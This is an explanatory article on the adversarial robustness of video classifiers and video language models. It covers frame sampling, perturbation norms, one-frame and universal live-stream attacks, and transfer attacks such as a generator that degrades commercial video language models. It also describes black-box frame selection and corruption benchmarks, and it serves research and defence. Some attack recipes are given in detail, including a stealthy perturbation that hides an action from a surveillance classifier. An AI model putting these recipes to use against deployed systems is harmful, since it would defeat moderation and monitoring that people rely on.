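# Adversarial robustness of sequence and video models to dropped frames, perturbed frames and changed pixels

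## How do video models read frames, and what can an attacker change?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving the right output when somebody deliberately alters its input. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that assign a label to a photograph. A video classifier assigns a label such as "drinking" or "punching" to a few seconds of video. Video classifiers have uses in content moderation, sports analysis and surveillance, so some people have a motive to make them fail.

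An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, so that the model's prediction changes but the right answer does not. An attacker can alter little in a photograph except the pixels, but can also change a video's order and length by removing, repeating or swapping frames. Other sequences can be altered in the same way, with words in text and short slices of sound in speech taking the place of frames. How much harm a change does depends a good deal on how the system picks frames and how the model combines them.

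### From file to label

Software first decodes the compressed video file into frames, each a grid of pixels with a red, a green and a blue value. The system then picks some of those frames according to a rule, called frame sampling, and groups them into clips, each with the fixed number of frames that the model takes in at once. The system resizes and crops the frames, and the model computes a score for every class from each clip. A final step, usually a plain average, turns the clip scores into one label for the whole video. The tests in *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on video classifiers, use much the same sequence of steps.

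A ten-second video at 25 frames per second has 250 frames. The model in *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022) takes clips of 16 frames, using every fourth frame, so one clip spans about two and a half seconds. At test time, the system takes seven clips from the video and three crops from each clip, then averages the 21 sets of scores. The seven clips contain at most 112 of the 250 frames. In *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) use a single clip of eight frames, taking one frame in every 32, which is about 3% of the video.

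Systems skip frames partly to save time. Even with sampling, loading and decompressing video lengthened one training run in *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* from 24.5 hours to 35.8. Systems also skip frames because neighbouring frames look much alike. The model in *VideoMAE* (2022) learns by filling in hidden parts of a video, and it learns best with about 90% of the video hidden.

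Video models sample frames by different rules, and an attacker who knows the rule knows which frames can affect the output. Dense sampling takes frames at a short, fixed stride from one stretch of the video. *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) divides the video into equal segments and takes one short snippet from each, so the sample always covers the whole length. In *SCSampler* (2019), a dedicated sampler picks the ten clips to classify, while the baselines pick ten at random, space ten evenly, or average over every non-overlapping clip.

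Four public datasets recur in the experiments. The sizes below come from *VideoMAE*, except the UCF101 count, which comes from *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018).

| Dataset | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 13,320 videos | 101 actions, among them sports and playing instruments |
| HMDB51 | about 3,500 training and 1,500 validation videos | 51 human actions |
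| Kinetics-400 | about 240,000 training and 20,000 validation videos of ten seconds | 400 human actions, filmed for YouTube |
| Something-Something v2 | about 169,000 training and 20,000 validation videos | 174 actions that differ mainly in their motion |

### How the model combines frames

Some video models use a convolutional neural network (CNN), a stack of layers that slide small filters across an image, to turn each frame t into a list of features xₜ. A recurrent network then reads these features in order and updates a running summary called the hidden state, hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b), where the W's and b are learned. Any change a perturbed frame makes to hₜ therefore feeds into hₜ₊₁ and every later state. The popular LSTM (long short-term memory) variant adds a memory cell, cₜ = fₜ⊙cₜ₋₁ + iₜ⊙gₜ, in which the gate fₜ sets how much of the old content stays and iₜ sets how much of the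 new candidate content gₜ enters (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). When fₜ stays near 1, the cell can retain information from an early frame for many steps. The network can output a prediction at every step, and designers merge these predictions differently. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, use only the output at the last frame. Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, average the probabilities over all 16 frames of a clip and then over clips. Ng, Hausknecht and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Short Snippets*, tried four merging rules and found that accuracy on clean video differed by less than 1%. The rule could matter more under attack, because an early frame can affect the label only through the network's memory if the system uses only the last output.

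A 3D convolutional network extends its filters through time as well as across the picture. In C3D, which Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, every filter covers 3×3 positions in three successive frames. Pooling layers halve the time axis four times, from 16 steps to one, which combines information from all the frames. Tran and colleagues also tried filters one frame deep, which in effect treat each frame separately, and these did clearly worse. Carreira and Zisserman built their 3D network, I3D, from an image classifier. They copied each 2D filter N times along the time axis and divided the weights by N, so that a video of one repeated photograph gives the same output as the photograph gave in the original classifier. In I3D, an early feature depends on 7 frames and a late one on up to 99, so one perturbed frame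 affects few features in the early layers and many in the later ones.

The simplest design, a frame-averaging network, classifies sampled frames one by one with an image network and averages the scores, g = (1/K) Σₖ f(frame k). Wang and colleagues use K = 25 at test time. To change the prediction by altering one of the 25 frames, an attacker has to move that frame's scores by 25 times the gap between the top two classes. Wang and colleagues average the raw scores, before the softmax step that would limit each one to the range from 0 to 1, so one extreme frame can in principle outweigh the other 24. If the network takes the maximum over frames instead, which they also tried, a single frame can set a class's score by itself. Averages and maxima don't depend on order, so reordering the sampled frames has no effect. Carreira and Zisserman point out that such a model therefore cannot tell opening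 a door from closing it.

A video transformer cuts each frame into patches, commonly 16×16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token, which includes a learned code for the patch's position in the frame and in time. Attention layers then update each token with a weighted sum over other tokens, where the weights depend on how well the two tokens match. Bertasius and colleagues use eight frames of 224×224 pixels, which makes 1,568 patches. In joint attention, each patch is compared with all of them and with an extra token used for classification, for a total of 1,569 comparisons. In divided attention, a patch attends first to the same position in the other frames and then to the rest of its own frame, for a total of 206 comparisons. With either method, any patch can influence any other within a single block of layers, even if they are far apart in time. Bertasius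 and colleagues also tested a version that compares patches only within a frame. It scored 76.9% on Kinetics-400, against 78.0% for divided attention, but 36.6% on Something-Something v2, against 59.5%. Because a model can do well on Kinetics with hardly any use of time, a finding that shuffled or missing frames do little harm there may not carry over to tasks where the label depends on motion.

In a video language model, a frame encoder, often a transformer, converts the sampled frames into vectors, and a connecting layer maps these into the format of the language model's word tokens. The language model processes them together with a written question and generates an answer word by word. Unless the user restricts the answers, the model doesn't score a fixed list of classes, so an attack can aim at a false description as well as a wrong label. Each frame takes many tokens, so these models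 often use only a sparse sample of frames from a long video.

### Three kinds of change

A perturbed frame keeps its position in the sequence but has changed pixel values. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023), which studies recurrent networks, distinguishes one-frame attacks from multi-frame attacks. In both, each altered frame x′ₜ must satisfy ‖x′ₜ − xₜ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget and ‖·‖ₚ is one of the norms defined below. The one-frame attacker chooses a single frame to alter, while the multi-frame attacker may alter all of them. If a sequence has two frames with one value each, the one-frame attacker can reach any point on a cross centred on the original, and the multi-frame attacker can reach any point in the square that contains the cross. A model may be right everywhere on the cross but wrong in a corner of the square. Robustness to multi-frame attacks therefore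 implies robustness to one-frame attacks with the same ε, but not the reverse.

When a frame is dropped, either the later frames move up to close the gap or another frame (a copy of a neighbour, a black frame or a frame from elsewhere) takes its place. The effect depends heavily on whether this happens before or after frame sampling. Suppose a system samples frames 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 60, and an attacker deletes frame 2 from the file. The model would never have received frame 2, but the same sampling rule now picks what used to be frames 0, 5, 9 and so on up to 61, so 15 of the 16 frames in the clip change. The new frames will look nearly the same as the old ones in a slow scene, but may not in a fast one.

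The attacker can also change pixels by any amount, as long as only a few of them change. Recolouring one pixel in each frame of a 16-frame clip alters 48 of some 2.4 million values, or 0.002%, though a viewer may well notice the dot. Adding a small patch or sticker is the same kind of attack.

### Measuring the size of a change

Write δ for the altered clip minus the original, value by value, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Four measures are in common use:

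- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the largest single change.
- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the root of the summed squares.
- ℓ0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0. (It is not strictly a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- ℓ2,1: ‖δ‖₂,₁ = Σₜ ‖δₜ‖₂, where δₜ is the change to frame t. Wei and colleagues use it to keep an attack to few frames.

A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and a clip of 16 such frames has 2,408,448. A common budget is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If the attacker changes all n values by the full amount, the ℓ2 size of the change is (8/255) × √n.

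| Every listed value changes by 8/255 | One image | One frame of the clip | All 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 48.7 |
| ℓ0 | 150,528 | 150,528 | 2,408,448 |
| ℓ2,1 | not used | 12.2 | 194.8 |

The same ℓ2 budget allows smaller changes per value when it covers a whole clip. A budget of 12.2 is enough to change every value of an image by 8/255, but every value of the clip by only 2/255. The ℓ2,1 measure also depends on how the change is spread across frames. A change of ℓ2 size 12.2 has an ℓ2,1 size of 12.2 if it is all in one frame and 48.7 if the attacker spreads it evenly over 16 frames. An optimiser that has to keep the ℓ2,1 size low will therefore tend to leave most frames unchanged.

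In a frame-averaging network, an attacker with a given ℓ∞ budget can shift the score of a clip of 16 identical frames by at most exactly as much as the score of one image, because averaging divides the sum of the 16 frames' shifts by 16. The table therefore doesn't prove that clips are four times easier to attack.

None of these measures can describe a dropped frame, because they subtract one sequence from another position by position, which requires sequences of equal length. Filling the gap restores the length but does not help much. If the fifth frame of a 16-frame clip is dropped, the later frames move up and a new frame is added at the end, then the last 12 positions all hold different frames, and δ mostly reflects how much the scene moved between one frame and the next. It could be close to zero for a shot of a parked car and very large for a football match. An ℓ∞ limit that covers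 every possible dropped frame would have to let a pixel change from black to white (ε = 1), and that limit allows any clip of the same length.

Edit distance, the least number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, handles this properly. Removing one frame from a file gives an edit distance of 1, whether the film shows the parked car or the football match. For the refilled clip, the distance is at most 2, from one deletion and one insertion. But edit distance counts a frame only as the same or different, so adding a faint perturbation to all 16 frames gives a distance of 16, just as replacing them all with frames from another film would.

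### Noise, access and proof

Random corruption is unintentional damage from cameras and networks, such as sensor noise, compression damage and lost frames. A worst-case change is the most harmful one that the budget allows, and it is far more harmful than random corruption of the same size. In a toy model, the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with all the weights equal in size. If every value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by an amount proportional to ε√n. If an attacker picks each direction, the effects all add up and the shift is proportional to εn. The ratio is √n, about 388 for the image and 1,552 for the clip. Real neural networks are not weighted sums, so these figures should not be taken literally, but they explain why a model that withstands noise can fail under a deliberate change of the same ℓ∞ size.

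An attacker's access to the model partly determines how close they can get to the worst case. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, so they can compute how the score responds to each pixel and repeatedly adjust the pixels in the most damaging direction. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. They can estimate those directions by submitting many slightly different videos, or prepare the attack on another model and hope it works on the target. An attacker who must upload a file, rather than pass pixel values directly to the model, also needs a change that still works after compression, resizing and frame sampling.

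Studies usually report two figures for an attack. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack changes as intended, and robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under that attack. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 videos correctly, and an attack that seeks any wrong label makes it mislabel 60 of those 80. The success rate is 75% and the robust accuracy is 20%. These figures apply only to the attack tested, and a better optimiser or more steps might make the model mislabel 15 of the remaining 20 videos. Plinskiy and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is "not a proof" that any classifier is secure.

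Certification tries to prove that no allowed change can alter a prediction. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the verifier encloses all allowed inputs in one shape and pushes that shape through the network, widening it where necessary so that it contains every possible output. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the resulting shape, the verifier certifies the input as robust. Such a verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input when an allowed change would alter the prediction. It can easily fail to certify an input that is robust, because the widened shape contains outputs that no allowed input produces. If it certifies 5 of the 100 videos above, certified accuracy is 5%, and the model's true robust accuracy against that set of changes lies between 5% and the 20% measured under the attack.

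A robustness certificate covers only the set of changes it was computed for. A certificate for every perturbation of a clip up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ does not cover the loss of a single frame. If a model labels a video by averaging scores over seven clips, a certificate for one clip does not guarantee the video's label.

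## How many frames must be perturbed to change the prediction?

The number depends mostly on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can often change the predicted label of a 32- or 40-frame clip by altering one frame, and on some convolutional networks this works on nearly every video. In one set of tests, attackers who could only query the model altered about six of 16 frames, but the tests were not designed to find the minimum. An attacker who doesn't know where a clip begins, or which frames the system samples, has good reason to alter every frame.

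### Every frame of a live stream

Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, attacked a C3D network that classifies clips of 16 consecutive frames from a live stream. Their attacker knows the network's parameters and can add perturbations to the stream between the camera and the classifier. The attacker has no time to compute a new perturbation for each scene, so Li and colleagues prepared a universal perturbation, which works on many different videos. The attacker still can't tell on which frame the classifier will start a clip.

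One experiment tested how much the starting frame matters by computing ordinary perturbations for the same frame at each of its 16 possible positions in a clip. If position made no difference, the perturbations would have a correlation of 1. The average correlation between two different positions was never above 0.47, and for some pairs it was 0.17. A perturbation computed for one starting frame is therefore largely wrong for another.

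Their solution starts with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into 16 frames of perturbation, p₁ to p₁₆, with no value larger than 10 of the 255 brightness steps. The attacker plays these 16 frames over the stream in a loop. A clip that starts three frames into the loop receives p₄, …, p₁₆, p₁, p₂, p₃, which is the same pattern rotated by three places. Only 16 rotations exist, so the generator can train on all of them. It minimises

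Σₒ { λ Σ −log[1 − Q(x + pₒ)] + Σ −log Q(x′ + pₒ) },

where pₒ is the pattern rotated by o places and Q is the probability that C3D gives to the true class. The clips x show the one action that the attacker wants to hide, and the clips x′ show all other actions. The first term is small when C3D gets the hidden action wrong. The second is small when it gets everything else right, so that a human operator has less reason to suspect anything.

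The action to be hidden in the main test on UCF101 was "applying lipstick". A perturbation trained without rotation made C3D mislabel 84.5% of lipstick clips when it was aligned with them, but only 68.3% on average over all alignments. Training with rotation raised the average to 84%, and C3D still labelled 87.5% of the other clips correctly. The gap was wider on Jester, a dataset of 27 hand gestures, where the perturbation hid "sliding hand right" in 85.1% of clips with rotation and 52.4% without. The stealth term helped keep C3D accurate on the other clips. A plain universal perturbation hid lipstick about as well (84.0%), but C3D then labelled only 45.2% of the other clips correctly, which somebody would probably notice.

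A simpler version adds the same perturbation to every frame, so the alignment doesn't matter. On UCF101 it did about as well as the rotating pattern. On Jester it caused 70.9% of "shaking hands" clips to be misclassified, against 79.0% for the rotating pattern. Li and colleagues suspect that C3D can recognise most UCF101 actions from appearance alone, so an attack there hardly needs to disturb the motion.

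### Every frame of an unknown model

A black-box attacker who prepares a perturbation on another model, called a surrogate, needs it to transfer to the target. Ordinary methods transfer poorly between video models. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (Li, Ni and Pang, 2025) reports that the standard iterative gradient attack succeeded on 11.9% of UCF101 videos and 15.5% of Kinetics-400 videos. The paper's proposed attack, BMTC, succeeded on 69.3% and 75.7%.

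BMTC exploits the link between actions and places, such as surfing and the sea. The attacker takes one video from each class, cuts the people and objects out of a frame, and trains the surrogate to recognise the remaining backgrounds as extra classes. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), then picks a misleading background for each frame of the victim's video. The attack mixes 80% frame with 20% background and uses the result to compute the gradient, the direction in which to change the pixels. One part of the loss pushes the clip towards the background's class. Another penalises neighbouring frames whose gradients point in different directions, and leaving out this penalty lowered the success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points.

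All this needs a fairly large perturbation. Li, Ni and Pang tried twelve pairs of surrogate and target on UCF101:

| Largest change per pixel value | Success rate over the twelve pairs |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 to 14% |
| 8/255 | 16 to 40% |
| 16/255 | 52 to 78% |
| 32/255 | 84 to 100% |

They settled on 16/255, because people easily notice the changes at 32/255.

Attackers have a further reason to alter every frame when the target is a video language model. These models sample long videos sparsely and by different rules, so a perturbation confined to a few frames may never reach the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, therefore trained a generator that takes any frame and outputs a perturbation of at most 16/255. The generator processes a video of several minutes in seconds, whereas an iterative attack would have to optimise every frame separately.

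The generator trained against one small open model, InternVL-2.5-1B, to make a weighted sum of three quantities as large as possible:

L = 0.1 L_sem + 20 L_vis + 10 L_aux.

L_sem is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so it grows as that answer becomes less likely. L_vis is the squared distance between the model's visual features for the clean frames and for the perturbed ones. L_aux, included to help the perturbation transfer, is the same distance in a separate, adversarially trained image network. The generator trained on captioned images for 1.4 million steps, then on questions about images, and finally on frames from real videos.

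The team then measured scores on MMBench-Video, a set of questions about videos, for seven models that the generator had not trained against. InternVL-2.5-8B fell from 1.61 to 1.42, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 1.59 to 1.39, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 1.88 to 1.70. The attack therefore transfers to commercial systems, but across all seven models the loss was only 6% to 14% of the clean score. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is how much larger the loss was, on average, than under the best earlier attack.

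One reason may be that some questions don't need the video. In an example from the paper, the attacked model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat but still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly, presumably from what it had learned in training. Other noise of this size would probably lower the scores less, since an older generator attack called GCMA lowered each of the five open models' scores by only 0.01 or 0.02 points.

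### What one frame can do to an average

In a network that averages class scores over T frames, the margin is the correct class's average score minus the runner-up's. An attacker who reduces this gap by s in one frame reduces the margin by s/T. If the margin is 0.5 and T = 8, changing the prediction through one frame requires s to exceed 4. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over k frames, the reduction in each must exceed 4/k, which is 0.5 when all eight frames are altered.

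Such a swing is possible with raw scores, where it multiplies the odds between the two classes in that frame by e⁴, or about 55, which is large but not implausible. If the network averages probabilities instead, the gap in one frame can change by at most 2, from 1 to −1. Perturbing one frame in eight then moves the average by at most 0.25, so the attacker needs at least three frames to overcome a margin of 0.5, however strong the perturbation.

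This arithmetic predicts a success rate only if the margins and swings are known, and the attack studies below don't report them. The studies do show that changing one frame can be enough to fool a frame-by-frame network. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) altered one frame out of 40 and fooled Inception-v3, an image network, on 70% of UCF101 videos. If the network had averaged probabilities, one frame could have moved the margin by at most 2/40 = 0.05, so most of the videos would have needed margins no larger than that. That isn't impossible, because the network was only 43% accurate before the attack.

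### How a recurrent network carries a change forward

Wei and colleagues attacked networks that combine a CNN with a recurrent network. They looked for a perturbation E, with one part Eₜ per frame, that minimises

λ Σₜ ‖Eₜ‖₂ − log[1 − p_y(X + E)],

where X is the clean video and p_y is the probability of the correct class y. The first term is the ℓ2,1 norm, and λ sets its weight. The second term gets smaller as the correct class becomes less likely.

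Any perturbation of a frame, however small, adds λ times its ℓ2 norm to the objective, so the optimiser leaves the frame unchanged unless the perturbation lowers the second term by more than that.

Wei and colleagues found that the perturbation in 40-frame UCF101 videos was concentrated in the early frames and faded to almost nothing towards the end. They then used a mask to set Eₜ, the perturbation to frame t, to zero outside the first few frames.

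| Frames perturbed (from the start) | Attack success rate | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The last column shows that the attacker made up for having fewer frames by changing each one more, which was possible because the objective penalises large changes but does not limit them. A fixed limit ε would probably have given lower success rates in the bottom rows.

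The recurrence hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b) shows how a change to frame 1 can still matter at frame 40. A small change δxₜ in the features of frame t changes the final state by approximately

δh_T ≈ J_T J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{t+1} Bₜ δxₜ, with J_k = diag(1 − h_k²) Wₕ and Bₜ = diag(1 − hₜ²) Wₓ.

Each J is a Jacobian, a matrix that measures how strongly one state responds to the state before it. A change in frame 1 is multiplied by 39 of these matrices by frame 40. If each shrinks the change by 10%, 1.6% of it remains, and if each enlarges it by 5%, it becomes 6.7 times as large. An LSTM's memory cell provides a more direct route, where each step multiplies the change by the gate fₜ. If the gate stays at 0.99, 68% of the change remains after 39 steps.

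Wei and colleagues tested part of this explanation by using a mask to restrict the perturbation to the first eight frames. The network still mislabelled later, untouched frames. The features of those frames were clean, so the error can only have come through the recurrent state. In one of the four examples they show, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again, as one would expect if the Jacobians shrink the change.

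Wei and colleagues also compared network types, this time perturbing the first 20 frames. The attack fooled the LSTM and the GRU (a simpler network with similar gates) on every video, the plain recurrent network on 95.2%, and a network that averages over frames on 87.3%. They attribute the difference to longer memory. The ranking is consistent with that explanation, but the gaps are small and the networks differ in other ways. They did not measure the product of Jacobians, so we can only guess how much a real video network shrinks or enlarges a change at each step.

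Early frames can be the better target if the system averages the network's outputs over all steps, because a change in frame 1 can affect 40 outputs and a change in frame 40 only one. If the system used only the last output and the Jacobians shrank the change, the last frames would be the better target.

### The frames that a 3D network weights most

Perturbing a single frame can be enough to change a 3D convolutional network's prediction, even though the network has no running state. In *Just One Moment* (2021), Hwang, Kim and colleagues tested three such networks on 32-frame clips from 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos. They attacked each frame position in turn, using 30 gradient steps and a strict limit on the change to each pixel value, and then focused on the most vulnerable position for each network.

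| Network and frame attacked | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, 31st frame | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast, 29th frame | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN, 1st frame | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

These rates are very high for so small a change. BMTC perturbed whole clips at 4/255 and never got above 14%. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that knowing the model's parameters helps an attacker more than being able to perturb the other 31 frames.

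The position of the frame made a great difference in two of the networks. I3D was vulnerable at every fourth frame from 3 to 31, and SlowFast at every fourth frame from 1 to 29. Attacks on the frames in between succeeded much less often.

Hwang and colleagues trace the pattern in I3D to its first two layers. The first is a convolution whose filters span five frames and move forward two frames at a time, and the second is a pooling layer that keeps every other output in time. Assuming the usual padding at the start of the clip, the outputs that remain are centred on frames 1, 5, 9, …, 29. The average sizes of a filter's weights on its five frames are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame dominates. The fifth frames are frames 3, 7, 11, …, 31, which are exactly the weak positions. Frame 3 is also the first frame of the next filter, so its weights add up to 0.11, compared with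 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for frames 4, 5 and 6.

SlowFast has a fast branch that takes all 32 frames and a slow branch that takes every fourth. The vulnerable frames are exactly the eight that go into both. The third network, ir-CSN, does not skip frames in its first layers and shows no such periodic pattern. It is vulnerable at every position, with an attack success rate of at least 75.4% when the perturbation limit is 16/255, and somewhat more vulnerable at the two ends of the clip.

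This explanation predicts the exact weak positions in two networks, which is unlikely to be luck. Random noise also did the most damage at the same worst positions, so the weakness is not specific to the attack algorithm. But Hwang and colleagues did not change a network to see whether the pattern changes with it, for instance by retraining I3D without the skipping. The closest thing to a control is ir-CSN, which is much deeper than the other two networks, so its different behaviour could have other causes.

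A one-frame attack is also hard to see. At 25 or 30 frames per second, the perturbed frame is on screen for 33 to 40 milliseconds. Fifteen volunteers who compared clean and attacked videos reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos. When they saw the perturbed frame as a still image, they usually noticed the larger perturbations. The test used only four source videos, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

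The regular spacing of the weak positions helps an attacker who faces a live stream, as in the 2018 attack on C3D. The attacker adds one universal perturbation frame to four frames in every 32, chosen so that one is sure to land on a weak position wherever the clip starts. This fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 70% of the time. However, the perturbation is more visible, since the universal versions needed changes of 32 to 64 brightness steps and the volunteers were shown none above 16. Hitting a weak position is also guaranteed only if the classifier takes consecutive frames. If it took every second frame, the weak positions would lie eight frames apart in the stream, and four perturbed frames could miss them all.

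### Letting an algorithm choose the frame

An attacker can search for the best frame to perturb without studying the architecture. Mu and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best of many options when each trial is slow. It attacks one frame, uses the results so far to estimate which other frame is likely to improve the attack most, and tries that one next. On 100 videos, it reached the same success rates as trying all 40 frames one by one, in 16 seconds per video instead of 70.

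Their attack does two things to the chosen frame. It changes pixel values, as the other attacks do, and it also shifts pixels slightly from their places, a little like a camera shake. The results for one perturbed frame on UCF101 show what each ingredient adds:

| Network | Changed values, first frame | Values and shifts, first frame | Values and shifts, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 53% | 56% | 57% |
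| Inception-v3 | 42% | 69% | 70% |
| I3D | 10% | 48% | 99.9% |

For I3D, choosing which frame to perturb raised the success rate from about 50% to nearly 100%, and the same happened on HMDB51. Mu and colleagues report a range of 99.5 to 100%. Only the choice of frame differs between the last two columns, so comparing them directly tests the claim that frames carry unequal weight in I3D. The comparison doesn't show why they do, but it is consistent with the account of Hwang and colleagues, in which the first frame is not one of the weak ones.

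The choice of frames hardly mattered for the LSTM, where the search mostly picked frames near the start anyway. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues saw in recurrent networks.

The 99.9% success rate came from an experiment that limited the attack to 100 optimisation steps but set no maximum size of change. Mu and colleagues also attacked I3D under fixed limits on the size of the change. One of these limits used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, on which identical pictures score 1. The attack succeeded 35.4% of the time when the attacked video had to score at least 0.98, and 96.2% of the time when the minimum was 0.96.

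The older method, Wei's attack on the first frame, does badly in this comparison. It fooled I3D on 10% of UCF101 videos, while Hwang and colleagues got 81% from their own implementation of it on Kinetics-400. The two teams used different data and different versions of I3D, and Hwang and colleagues do not say how many frames their implementation altered. A success rate for attacking one frame on I3D means little unless we also know which frame was perturbed, the perturbation budget and the version of the network.

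Choosing which frames to perturb is harder when the attacker sees only the model's top label and its probability. A clip of 16 frames has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible selections, too many to test when each test takes thousands of queries. Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small recurrent network, the agent, to select the frames. The agent takes features of all 16 frames as input and gives each frame a probability of being selected. The attack then perturbs the selected frames by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255.

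To estimate the gradient, the attack makes 48 versions of the video, 24 with small random changes and 24 with the exact opposites of those changes. It queries the model with each version and weights each change by the probability the model returns. After the attack, the agent receives a reward. The term with the largest weight rises as the mean perturbation falls, and drops to −1 if the attack uses more than 30,000 queries. Two terms with smaller weights reward frames that differ from one another and represent the video well. The agent then adjusts its probabilities and the process repeats.

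| Target | Attack success rate | Frames perturbed, of 16 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 86% | 5.9 | 9,402 |
| Recurrent network, UCF101 | 63% | 6.1 | 6,132 |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 98% | 7.8 | 24,949 |
| Recurrent network, HMDB51 | 64% | 6.0 | 18,868 |

An earlier method, which ranks the frames once and does not learn from the attack, perturbed about 12.5 frames per UCF101 clip for C3D and succeeded on 79% of the clips. Learning from the attack's results therefore roughly halved the number of frames. Forcing the model to give one particular wrong label was much harder, with a success rate between 32% and 41% using up to 60,000 queries, although the two rival methods never succeeded.

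Six frames is not the minimum, because the reward contains no term for the number of frames. Yan and colleagues tested a variant that controls this number against C3D on ten videos. Perturbing half the frames fooled the network on all ten videos, and perturbing 30% of them, about five frames, fooled it on six.

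## What happens when frames are dropped, repeated, reordered or never sampled?

Most video classifiers lose only modest accuracy when a faulty network connection damages some frames at random. On Kinetics, several still correctly label most of the videos they normally classify correctly when the frames are shuffled or when a single frame is repeated for the whole clip. They lose more accuracy under these changes on Something-Something v2, where many labels depend on the order of events. An attacker who chooses which frames to drop could do more harm than these results suggest, because an average over random losses can hide the worst cases. Even without an attacker, some systems skip so many frames that they miss whole events.

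### What takes the place of a missing frame

Suppose an object moves 5 pixels to the right in every frame of an eight-frame clip, and frames 4 and 5 go missing. The model's input then depends on how the system fills the gap.

| How the system fills the gap | Position of the object in the eight frames |
|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 |
| Later frames move up | 5, 10, 15, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 |
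| Last visible frame repeated | 5, 10, 15, 15, 15, 30, 35, 40 |
| Frames interpolated from their neighbours | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 |

Closing the gap changes five of the eight frames and makes the object jump 15 pixels at once. Repeating the last visible frame changes only two frames, but the object stops and then jumps. Interpolation restores the clip almost perfectly here because the motion is steady. If the object had bounced off a wall during the gap, interpolation would have replaced the bounce with a smooth path. Interpolation also needs the frame after the gap, so a live system would have to wait for it.

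Real networks rarely remove a frame this cleanly, because they carry compressed video. The common H.264 format stores a few complete pictures, called keyframes, and describes most other frames by how they differ from earlier ones. If a packet of keyframe data is lost, the frames that build on that keyframe are damaged too. A lost packet can therefore perturb a run of frames, smearing colours or misplacing blocks, without dropping any.

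### Damage from a faulty network

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, measured the effect of video corruption on two datasets, Mini Kinetics-C (200 classes from Kinetics) and Mini SSV2-C (87 classes from Something-Something v2). They applied twelve kinds of corruption to the validation videos, each at five levels of severity. Three kinds concern transmission: lost packets, flipped bits, and a frame rate different from that used in training. All the models were trained on clean video and took 32-frame clips as input.

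The table gives accuracy on clean video and the percentage points lost under each corruption, averaged over the five severities. The first figure in each cell is for Mini Kinetics-C and the second for Mini SSV2-C.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Packet loss | Bit errors | Changed frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 69.4 / 58.2 | 6.5 / 7.4 | 9.5 / 14.4 | 1.1 / 10.7 |
| I3D | 70.5 / 58.5 | 7.6 / 7.2 | 11.1 / 14.2 | 1.6 / 9.5 |
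| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2 / 53.0 | 6.9 / 6.1 | 10.4 / 12.7 | 1.1 / 10.1 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0 / 57.4 | 7.1 / 6.9 | 10.8 / 13.7 | 1.1 / 10.1 |
| SlowFast | 69.2 / 48.7 | 7.0 / 6.9 | 12.5 / 12.6 | 0.7 / 11.6 |
| X3D-M | 62.6 / 49.9 | 6.7 / 6.0 | 11.3 / 11.5 | 1.6 / 10.4 |
| TAM | 66.9 / 61.8 | 7.2 / 7.5 | 11.0 / 13.9 | 1.9 / 11.9 |
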